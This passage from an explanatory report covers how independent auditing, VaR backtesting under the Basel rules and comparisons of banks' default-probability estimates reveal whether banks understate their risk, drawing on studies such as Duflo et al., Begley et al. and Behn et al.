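Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but no randomly chosen group went without it that year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little to take samples, they would still have a reason to make up the results. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get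 a much smaller effect than the trial did.

### From checking measurements to checking assumptions

The trial is strong evidence that checkers report more truthfully when they don't depend on the firm for work and someone checks them too. It is much weaker evidence about firms that write risk models, because the plants wrote no model and the auditors' misconduct was falsifying measurements. The plants could still influence the result, since they knew the audit dates in advance and could run more cleanly on those days, in which case even an independent auditor would accurately record an unrepresentative reading.

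Regulators could easily assign reviewers at random to a bank's risk model or an offset developer's baseline and pay them from a central fund. Repeat measurement is harder to copy, because a second review of a baseline gives only another opinion, whereas a second visit to a chimney gives a good idea of whether the first reading was right. The many-team projects show how much honest opinions can differ. Reviewers paid for agreeing with a second reviewer might learn to predict each other's views instead of looking for the truth. Paying for accuracy would work best where outcomes are known soon enough to score the reviewer, as they are for daily trading losses.

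In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested judgements closer to a model reviewer's. They gave 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, they had to decide whether a company should record spending as an immediate expense or as an asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved 29% of its accounts, against 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not by a statistically significant amount.

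The difference in approvals came from just one detail in a questionnaire, with no real client or fee. The participants also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. Real clients might therefore have a larger influence. But this is a single experiment with a modest effect, and Moore and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, so it can't show how often a client's influence changes the outcome of an ordinary audit.

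Credit ratings provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the rated companies pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A rating, much like a bank's PD, is a judgement about the risk of default, so this result is closer to model review than the Gujarat trial is, but it is less conclusive because nobody assigned the companies to agencies at random.

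Moore and colleagues also asked whether people know that their judgement is biased. In their second experiment, 112 volunteers negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. The agents first estimated the company's value publicly, when they had reason to favour their own side. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate and could earn an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a valuation by independent experts. A third experiment varied how close the agent's relationship with the client was. In both experiments, people who had argued for one side remained biased when they tried to judge impartially. Because the public and private estimates were similar, Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their biased assessments.

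A $3 bonus gives people little reason to reconsider, and a professional who could lose a licence might try harder. But if the conclusion holds for professional modellers and reviewers, it weakens the case for fines. The threat of a fine deters a bank only if the bank knows that it is understating its risk. A reviewer who sincerely believes a lenient judgement has no reason to change it, however large the fine, so a regulator would do better to change who hires the reviewer.

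## Testing trading-risk models against daily losses

Trading is one of the few areas where a regulator can check a bank's risk model without relying on a reviewer's opinion. The bank forecasts its risk every evening, and its gain or loss is known the next day. Comparing a model's past forecasts with these results is called backtesting, and since the late 1990s regulators have used it to adjust how much capital banks need for trading.

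The bank forecasts its portfolio's value-at-risk (VaR). The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the next day's loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Suppose the portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of €4.3 million. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 × €4.3 million, or about €10 million, and the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100.

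Most banks don't assume that gains and losses follow a bell curve. Three of the five large American banks studied in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) used a standard method called historical simulation. The bank calculates how much its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 750 trading days, for example, and ranks the results. The 99% VaR is then roughly the eighth-largest loss. The five banks used between one and five years of history and updated it at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly, so banks can also choose among permissible assumptions when they use this method.

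Under the original rules, a bank's capital requirement for trading was normally three times its average ten-day VaR, which banks usually estimated by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. A one-day VaR of €10 million therefore required about €95 million of capital. Reporting €8 million instead would have lowered the requirement by €19 million.

### How the 1996 test works

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the test. The bank compares each day's result with the one-day VaR from the evening before, and any day with a loss larger than the VaR is an exception. Every quarter it counts the exceptions over the past year (about 250 trading days). Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The multiplier starts at three and rises with the count.

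An accurate 99% model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If one day's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of exactly k exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The chance of zero to four is 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more. The table compares an accurate model with two that cover fewer days than they should. It also gives the multipliers in the current rules, the Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, which call the middle zone amber. These multipliers are about half as high as the earlier ones because the Committee has changed the risk measure they multiply, but they rise in almost the same proportions.

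| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
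| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model that covers only 98% of days stays inside it in about 44%. No single cutoff makes it unlikely both that an accurate model is rejected and that an inaccurate one is accepted. If the supervisor rejected only models with seven or more exceptions, it would reject an accurate model in 1.4% of years but accept the model with 98% coverage in 76%. The Committee therefore used three zones.

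If results follow a bell curve, a VaR meant to cover 99% of days is about 12% too low when it covers only 98%, and about 19% too low when it covers 97%.

In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to document and explain every exception. An exception may occur because an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly or because the model treats some instruments too crudely. It may also result from bad luck, or from losses on positions that traders opened after the evening's forecast. The Committee treats misreported positions as the most serious of these causes and doesn't want to penalise bad luck. In the red zone, the increase should be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances, because an accurate model would almost never have ten exceptions.

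The Committee set the increases so that an inaccurate model would again require about as much capital as an accurate one. If daily results follow a bell curve, the increases nearly achieve this. A bank whose VaR covers 97% of days reports 19% less risk, but its multiplier averages about 3.6, compared with 3.05 for a bank with an accurate model, so it holds about 4% less capital in the long run. Larger understatements save more because the multiplier cannot exceed four. A bank that covers only 95% of days would hold about 9% less, unless its supervisor withdrew approval for the model. The bank also saves capital immediately, while its multiplier rises only after exceptions have accumulated.

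### Testing the number and timing of exceptions

Statisticians have developed more formal tests. In 1995 Paul Kupiec, who later co-wrote the pre-commitment proposal, published one that compares how well two explanations fit the record. One is that each day has the promised 1% chance of an exception. The other is that the chance equals the rate at which exceptions actually occurred. With x exceptions in T days, the test statistic is:

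LR = −2 ln [ (0.99ᵀ⁻ˣ × 0.01ˣ) / ((1 − x/T)ᵀ⁻ˣ × (x/T)ˣ) ]

For an accurate model, LR should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples. Seven exceptions in 250 days give an LR of 5.5, so the test rejects the model, while six give 3.6, so the model passes. A model that covers 98% of days has six or fewer exceptions in 76% of years, so the formal test usually fails to reject it too.

The number of exceptions also doesn't show when they happened. Four exceptions spread over a year and four on consecutive days both leave a bank in the green zone, but the second pattern suggests that the model's risk estimates didn't rise when markets became more dangerous. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen proposed a test that compares the chance of an exception on the day after another exception with the chance on the day after a day without one. If the model is accurate, both should be 1%. For four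 consecutive exceptions in 250 days, the statistic is about 23, far above the same cut-off of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the number of exceptions and their timing.

The usual form of Christoffersen's test compares only consecutive days, so it can miss exceptions that fall in the same month but a few days apart.

### Overstated risk before 2007

The first studies of banks' actual forecasts found that banks tended to overstate their risk, even though understating it would have saved them capital. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) analysed daily results from six large American banks between January 1998 and March 2000. An accurate model would have had about five exceptions in 500 days, but only one bank had more than three. Four banks reported a VaR that was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss they actually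 exceeded on 1% of days.

The few exceptions were large, and almost all of them came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At two banks, the average loss on those days exceeded the VaR by about as much as the average VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a simple formula that forecasts volatility from a bank's recent profits and losses, without using its current positions. The formula did about as well overall with lower VaRs, and it reacted much faster. During those three months, the formula's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%.

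Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that Canadian banks were even more cautious. The six largest had 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when an accurate 99% model would have produced about 74. The banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%.

Several things could explain this. Many banks included fees and commissions in their daily results, which made losses smaller, but left them out of the VaR. When combining desks' figures, some also underestimated how much gains on one desk tend to offset losses on another. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, added that supervisors penalize a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few, so it may hold some extra capital to stay safely in the green zone.

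### The exceptions of 2007 to 2009

This caution ended during the financial crisis. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly reports from 16 American, Canadian and European commercial banks. An accurate model would have about 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
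| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The models were too cautious in most years and failed when losses were greatest, although the average for the whole period looks almost right. O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern at five American banks. Over the full period, four of the five had exception rates close enough to 1% to pass the counting test, but all five failed the test for clustering. Before June 2007, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice the level that their actual losses exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, all five had significantly too many exceptions.

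Models that adjust slowly to changes in volatility explain much of this. If market volatility doubles overnight and the bank's VaR stays the same, the chance of an exception rises from 1% to about 12% a day, which would produce about eight exceptions in a quarter. With historical simulation over 750 days, each new large loss moves the VaR by only one place in the ranking of daily losses, so the VaR may take months to catch up. At two of the banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, VaRs increased very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses.

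### Whether banks short of capital understate more

A slow model can be an honest mistake. To look for gaming, Begley and colleagues tested whether exceptions became more common after a bank's equity (its shareholders' capital as a share of assets) had fallen. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only 1% of days. An increase in exceptions therefore means the forecast was too low for the risk the bank had taken.

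When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during the quarter. This estimate controls for permanent differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%, which would reduce the capital required for trading by a fifth. The effect was larger at banks with more trading relative to their equity, and after a bank's share price fell, when raising new capital would have been harder.

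The crisis may still have caused both problems, since a badly prepared bank could have lost equity and had a model that failed. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping 2007, when models had the least time to adjust, and by controlling for a bank's exceptions in the previous quarter; the result held both times.

The study also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with up to three exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to stay green, so it had good reason to avoid more. A bank with four or more could expect closer scrutiny anyway and had less to lose from understating its risk. Banks below the boundary averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks just above it averaged 2.38. But only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, and past exceptions are also a sign of a bad model, so some difference would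 be expected even without gaming. Low equity was associated with a larger increase in exceptions above the boundary than below it, which is better evidence of gaming, though the estimate is imprecise.

Outside the crisis, the link between equity and exceptions was too weak to distinguish from chance once Begley and colleagues allowed for differences between banks and quarters. The study is good evidence that banks short of capital made worse forecasts during the crisis, and fairly good evidence that incentives contributed. It can't show that a particular bank meant to understate its risk.

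Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, provide evidence on how a bank could report lower risk without breaking any rules. They hand-collected data on banks' choices of simulation method, holding period and length of historical data, and found that each choice was associated with systematic differences in reported risk. Banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

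### How banks can overstate and understate risk

These findings are compatible because a bank can shade down a cautious forecast and still overstate its risk. Suppose one bank always reports a VaR of €10 million, and another with identical positions but less equity reports €8 million. In calm markets, the true 99% VaR is €5 million. In a crisis it is €15 million. If results follow a bell curve, the banks can expect these numbers of exceptions in a quarter:

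| Reported VaR | Exceptions in a calm quarter | Exceptions in a crisis quarter |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | Almost none | 3.8 |
| €8 million | Almost none | 6.8 |

In calm markets both banks seem to overstate their risk, and a supervisor can't tell from the counts that one has cut its forecast by 20%. The counts differ only in the crisis, when both forecasts are too low. This could explain why Begley and colleagues found little sign of banks understating their risk outside the crisis, although they would have found the same if banks understated it only during the crisis.

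The timing makes the capital penalty less useful. A bank can benefit for years from a forecast that is too low before markets become volatile enough to reveal the error, and the multiplier then rises when the bank can least afford to hold more capital.

### Losses that lie beyond the VaR

A portfolio with a perfectly accurate model can pass the test and still carry enormous risk. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a rare market event. It earns €1 million on 99.1% of days and loses €100 million on the other 0.9%. Because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days, its 99% VaR shows no loss, and the bank would need no VaR-based capital for this business.

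Each €100 million loss counts as an exception, but the bank can expect only 2.25 of them a year, so it will stay in the green zone in about 92% of years. A year with four such losses would still leave it in the green zone, even though it would have lost €154 million overall.

The 1996 framework recommends that supervisors look at the size of losses, since a loss far beyond the VaR is more worrying than one slightly beyond it. This would quickly reveal the problem once a large loss occurred, but if the chance of such a loss were one in a thousand each trading day, the bank would have a 78% chance of going a whole year without one. A trader who wanted to lower the VaR could look for positions that replace frequent moderate losses with rare extreme ones.

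The Basel Committee has since changed the measure that determines capital. *MAR33 Internal models approach*, its current standard for calculating the requirement, uses expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. In the insurance example, those days consist of the 0.9% with a €100 million loss and another 1.6% with a €1 million gain, so the expected shortfall is:

(0.9% × €100m − 1.6% × €1m) / 2.5% ≈ €35m

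For a portfolio whose results follow a bell curve, the expected shortfall is almost equal to the 99% VaR. The change therefore mainly affects portfolios with unusually large rare losses.

Expected shortfall is harder to test than VaR, which gives a yes-or-no result every day with a probability known in advance. To test expected shortfall, the supervisor has to compare the forecast with the average result on only about six days a year, and the largest losses dominate that average. In the insurance example, about 10% of years would have no large loss, and the worst six days of such a year would show an average gain of €1 million. In a year with four large losses, the worst six days would show an average loss of €66 million. The correct forecast would be an average loss of €35 million in both years.

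O'Brien and Szerszen had the same difficulty with real data. Their estimates of expected shortfall, based on banks' past profits and losses, were reasonably close before the crisis but imprecise and too low during it. The Basel Committee's current rules avoid the problem by setting capital with expected shortfall while still backtesting VaR. A supervisor can therefore confirm that a bank's losses exceed VaR as often as expected, but learns little about whether the bank has estimated the size of those losses correctly.

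### Checks on individual trading desks

A bank-wide test can miss a bad model on one desk if the models on other desks are good. The Basel Committee's backtesting standard now also requires a test of each desk. A desk loses permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. These limits are generous enough that a 99% VaR covering only 95% of days would stay within the first one in about 52% of years.

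Desks also have to pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares two calculations of each day's profit or loss. One comes from the risk model. The other comes from the systems the desk uses to value its trades, and shows what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost at the day's prices. It leaves out trades made during the day, so both calculations cover the same positions.

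Suppose a desk trades options, which become more valuable when traders expect larger price swings, but its risk model leaves out those expectations. On a day when share prices barely move and expected swings fall sharply, the desk's systems might show a loss of €3 million and the risk model almost none. One such day proves little, so the test uses 250 days. It ranks the days from worst to best under each calculation and measures how closely the rankings agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It also finds the largest gap between the two calculations in the share of days that fall below any given result. A desk is in the green zone if the ranking agreement is above 0.80 and the largest gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and has to use the regulator's standard formula, if the agreement is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12.

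This test uses every day's result, so it can detect a missing risk long before that risk causes an exception. Both calculations start from price changes that have already happened, so a model can reproduce yesterday's result perfectly and still greatly underestimate the chance of a crash. Each desk therefore has to pass the backtest as well.

### What makes backtesting work

Supervisors need frequent outcomes because, even with daily data, it takes a long time to tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, a supervisor could reject any 99% VaR model with 16 or more exceptions. This rule would wrongly reject an accurate model about 5% of the time, and about 15% of the time it would fail to reject a model that covers only 98% of days. With one forecast a year, collecting the same evidence would take 1,000 years. Results also have to arrive soon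 enough for the supervisor to act while the bank is still using the model and can still pay a penalty.

More data helps only if conditions stay reasonably stable, but over four years a bank will change its positions and probably its model, and markets may change even faster. After the war in Ukraine disrupted markets, VaR models at European banks with large Russian derivatives positions started failing their tests. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reports that the banks' risk managers thought this was unfair. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter. This would account for a shock that hit every bank, but it could still penalise an honest bank whose positions were unusually exposed to that shock.

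The supervisor must also test the model against a record the bank cannot alter. For years, many banks could influence that record considerably. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (2010), Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson examined the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks from 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% tested their VaR against results that excluded both fees and trading during the day. Those banks averaged 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. Frésard and colleagues estimate that including the extra income could reduce an average bank's capital requirement for trading by 17%.

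The rules often allowed banks to count the extra income, so this wasn't falsification, and it didn't always help the bank. La Caixa, a Spanish bank, published its results both with and without that income. In 2007, it had 8 exceptions without the extra income and 3 with it. In 2008, volatile trading during the day reversed the effect, and the bank had 5 exceptions without the extra income and 9 with it.

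The current rules exclude fees and commissions from daily results. They require banks to count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the previous evening's positions held fixed, and to use the higher number. A day with a missing result or VaR also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. It can still replace its model, as JPMorgan did for one portfolio in 2012. It also has some control over results for contracts that rarely trade, because its own staff may have to estimate their value when there is no market price. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that trading firms have some discretion over when they report gains and losses on such contracts. A bank could avoid an exception by spreading one large loss over several days so that each day's loss stays below its VaR.

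## Comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower

A bank may wait years to find out whether it judged a corporate borrower correctly, whereas a trading desk can check its forecasts every day. Researchers who study loans have therefore compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. The estimates are comparable because the probability of default (PD) describes the borrower, not the loan. Loan contracts usually state that a company in default on one loan is in default on all of them, so two banks that lend to the same company should report roughly the same PD, even if they charge different interest or hold different collateral.

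### From a PD to a capital requirement

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, offered banks two ways to calculate the capital they need for loans. Under the standard approach, the unsecured part of a loan to a company without an external credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, whatever the bank thinks of the borrower. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the capital requirement depends on four numbers: the probability of default (PD), the loss given default (LGD, the share of its claim that the bank would lose), the exposure at default (the amount the borrower would owe by then) and the loan's remaining maturity in years (M). In the foundation version of this approach, the bank estimates only the PD and the regulator supplies standard values for the rest. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all four.

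The Basel Committee's formula for corporate loans gives the capital required per euro of exposure:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

N(x) is the probability that a variable following a standard bell curve falls below x, and G is the inverse of N. The formula assumes that a company defaults when its financial health falls below a threshold, G(PD). Its financial health depends partly on the economy and partly on factors specific to the company. R measures how much it depends on the economy. R equals 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in 1,000 would be worse.

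The N term is therefore the share of such borrowers that would default in that severe year. The formula subtracts the PD because banks should cover average losses with provisions, then multiplies the result by the LGD to turn defaults into losses. The final fraction raises the requirement for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. In that fraction, b equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

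For a borrower with a PD of 0.38%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Dependence on the economy, R | 21.9% |
| Default rate in the one-in-1,000 year | 8.33% |
| Less the PD | 7.95% |
| Times the LGD of 45% | 3.58% |
| Times the maturity factor of 1.37 | 4.89% |
| Times 1.06, a general increase that Basel II added | 5.19% |

The median probability of default (PD) in the German data that Behn and colleagues studied was about 0.38%. At that PD, a bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the PD was 22% too low, and should have been 0.49%, the bank should have held €5.85, or about 13% more.

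The capital requirement rises steeply at low probabilities of default (PDs) and more slowly at high ones. Cutting a PD from 0.75% to 0.25% frees €2.82 of capital per €100, while an equal cut from 3.0% to 2.5% frees only €0.53.

### The same firm under two sets of rules

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the internal ratings approach, but they made about half of the loans. Each submitted a plan for moving its loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, usually over five years. A bank could move a portfolio only after it had used the portfolio's models internally for at least three years and the supervisor had approved them. It couldn't then move the portfolio back or remove individual loans from it.

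During those years, a company might have had one loan in an approved portfolio at one bank and another in a portfolio awaiting approval at a second bank. The second bank also reported a PD, because the supervisor needed it to judge the model, but that PD didn't affect the bank's capital requirement.

Behn and colleagues compared such loans using the German central bank's register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. The table gives the averages for all loans by the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

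| | Approved portfolios | Portfolios awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the model-based rules | 49% | 59% |
| Losses as a share of lending | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In each of the five years, banks predicted fewer defaults in the approved portfolios than occurred. Differences between borrowers can't explain the lower probabilities of default (PDs), because the gap remained when the researchers compared loans to the same firm in the same year. PDs used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than other PDs. The 22% figure also accounts for differences between banks in each year.

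Part of that gap may come from the loans awaiting approval. Banks slightly overestimated defaults on those loans, perhaps to satisfy the supervisor examining their models. But that caution can't explain why defaults exceeded the PDs in the approved portfolios.

To estimate the effect on capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the loans in approved portfolios into four groups with equal numbers of loans. They then replaced each group's average probability of default with its actual default rate.

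| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the PD | Unsecured lending | Capital based on reported PDs | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €580bn | €10.8bn | €35.1bn |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €147bn | €5.8bn | €11.5bn |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €121bn | €8.0bn | €11.4bn |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €156bn | €21.1bn | €22.3bn |
| All | | €1,003bn | €45.6bn | €80.3bn |

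The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. This rough figure may well be too high. Even honest estimates contain errors, and sorting loans by reported PD puts those with the most underestimated PDs into the lowest group, which accounts for €24.4 billion of the total. The calculation also counts a small loan's default as heavily as a large one's, so it would overstate the shortfall if large loans defaulted less often. Still, if the errors were all honest, the highest group should have had fewer defaults than its PDs implied, but it too had more.

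### Evidence of motive

Interest rates can indicate whether a bank believed the low PD it reported, because a bank that thought a borrower was safer should have been willing to charge it less. Behn and colleagues found that loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's PDs had interest rates one to two percentage points higher than other loans to the same firm in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew about risk that they left out of their PDs.

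The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the evidence on PDs. The register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments. They could do this for only 1,677 of the 50,798 observations in the same-firm comparison. A bank may also charge more because the borrower has few alternatives, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that the bank considers the borrower riskier.

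As the detection inequality predicts, the German banks mostly understated PDs more where they had more to gain. For the same firm in the same year, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% reported a PD about 9% lower than a bank with a ratio of 15%. In the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, PDs were too high on average. Banks that earned more of their income from lending, and so had more to gain from a lower charge on loans, also reported lower PDs. The understatement was proportionally largest for the safest borrowers, where the curve is steepest. This also held when comparing loans to the same firm, a method that doesn't depend on sorting loans by reported PD.

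The evidence that banks understated risk more when they had more discretion is weaker. Under the advanced version, where banks estimate all four inputs, risk weights were lower than under the foundation version, although loss rates were higher. But in the last three years of the study, PDs were further below actual defaults under the foundation version. Banks on the advanced version may have reduced their capital requirements through their LGDs instead, where understatement would be harder for a supervisor to spot. With full controls, most of the differences between the two versions were estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from chance.

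### New loans and old ones

Among 7,685 observations of lending relationships that moved to the new rules during the study, the change in PD was too small to distinguish from chance. Banks therefore don't appear to have simply lowered the PDs of their existing borrowers when a portfolio moved.

In portfolios under the new rules, the understatement was larger for loans made in the first 12 months after the reform than for loans made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points by 2009 and about 1 point by 2010. There was no such difference between newer and older loans in portfolios still under the standard approach.

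This pattern fits gaming by banks that wanted to avoid attention. A supervisor would notice a sudden fall in the PDs of existing borrowers, but a new borrower has no earlier figure for comparison. A loan officer can, for example, leave out doubts about the firm's management without changing the approved model. But the pattern also fits a more innocent explanation, which economists call the winner's curse.

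Suppose three banks honestly assess a firm whose true probability of default (PD) is 1% and arrive at 0.7%, 1.0% and 1.3%. The estimates are right on average, but the bank with the lowest one offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so only its 0.7% appears in the register. Model-based rules strengthen this effect because a low PD estimate also reduces the capital the loan requires. Banks on the new rules did expand their lending most to firms with low PDs.

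Behn and colleagues accept that a winner's curse may have occurred, but they point to the higher interest rates as evidence that banks knew about the risk. A bank that won a borrower because it sincerely underestimated the risk should have charged less. The winner's curse also doesn't readily explain why banks short of capital assigned lower PDs to the same firm. It is still the hardest rival explanation to rule out, and it probably accounts for some of the gap.

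### Other explanations for the German results

Even if the banks moved their safest portfolios to their own models first, that would explain only the lower average probability of default (PD). It wouldn't explain why PDs differed for the same firm or why the approved portfolios had a higher default rate. There is also evidence against the possibility that banks first moved the portfolios whose models most underestimated risk. Supervisors approved the best-tested models first, and these were better at distinguishing which borrowers would default. A model that underestimated risk should also have done so for both old and new loans.

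The recession alone doesn't seem to explain why banks underestimated defaults. PDs come from past data, so defaults should exceed them in a downturn, but the same banks didn't underestimate defaults in portfolios awaiting approval during the same recession. The difference in error between the two kinds of portfolio also continued through the recovery, falling only from 1.6 percentage points in 2008 to 1.0 in 2012.

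A third possibility is that regulation made the models too rigid. Banks could change interest rates freely, and although they could also override a model's PD, doing so often would attract the supervisor's attention. If rigidity were the cause, the advanced version, which gave banks more discretion, should have worked better. Judging by risk weights and losses, it seems to have worked worse, but the comparison is imprecise, so this is a weak test.

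Behn and colleagues favor the explanation that banks used their discretion to reduce capital, but they don't accuse the banks of fraud. The evidence makes this explanation more likely than any single alternative. Supervisors could easily have missed the behavior because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, so they had fewer defaults to learn from than the researchers did, and they didn't see the interest rates.

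### Banks that share the same loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks fund the same loan, so their PDs refer to the same borrower and contract. Plosser and Santos (2018), *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital report lower risk estimates for loans they share with other banks. The working-paper version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), gives detailed figures covering 14,870 loans and 15 large banks that reported to American supervisors between 2010 and 2013.

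The study measures how far each bank's PD lies from the median PD of the banks that share the loan. One bank's PDs were 25% below the median on average, while another's were 69% above it. A Tier 1 ratio (best-quality capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with a PD 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the PD gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%.

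To test whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic in general, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The same bank reported lower PDs, relative to the other lenders, when its capital was lower. They also examined banks that had arranged a new loan and so were unlikely to have joined it merely because their models gave the borrower a low PD. The link between low capital and low PDs was at least as strong for these banks. It was weaker when the borrower was a listed company, because more public information about these companies leaves banks less room for discretion.

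At eight banks with enough data, the researchers also tested how well PDs explained the interest rates on new loans. The PDs explained rates less well at banks with less capital, which suggests that these banks knew things about their borrowers that they hadn't put into their PDs. Eight banks are a small sample, but the result agrees with the German evidence on interest rates.

In the German study, Behn and colleagues expected banks to understate PDs more for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a safe borrower's PD frees a lot of capital. In the American study, Plosser and Santos expected more understatement for risky borrowers, because a bank needs a larger cut to free the same amount. Both teams found what they expected. The results are compatible because the German study measured proportional differences and the American one measured percentage points. A bank that understates every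 PD by 20% takes 0.04 points off a PD of 0.2% and a full point off a PD of 5%. But if the same relationship between PD and required capital can support either prediction, neither result alone is strong evidence that banks understate PDs to save capital.

The two studies also treat banks awaiting approval differently. Some of the American banks were still in a trial period, when their PDs didn't yet determine their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to develop models that would lower those requirements later. If German banks reasoned the same way, the PDs in their portfolios awaiting approval were already too low, and the 22% to 29% gap understates the effect of the rules. But the PDs in those portfolios overestimated defaults, which suggests that this wasn't a large problem.

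Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks and reached a milder conclusion about PDs. The banks differed substantially on individual loans, but only a few were consistently above or below the median. Many differed consistently in their LGDs, with significant effects on capital. Comparisons that focus on PDs, as both larger studies do, could therefore miss much of the gaming under the advanced approach. Differences in LGD are harder to interpret, however, because one bank may really be better than another at recovering money from a bankrupt borrower.

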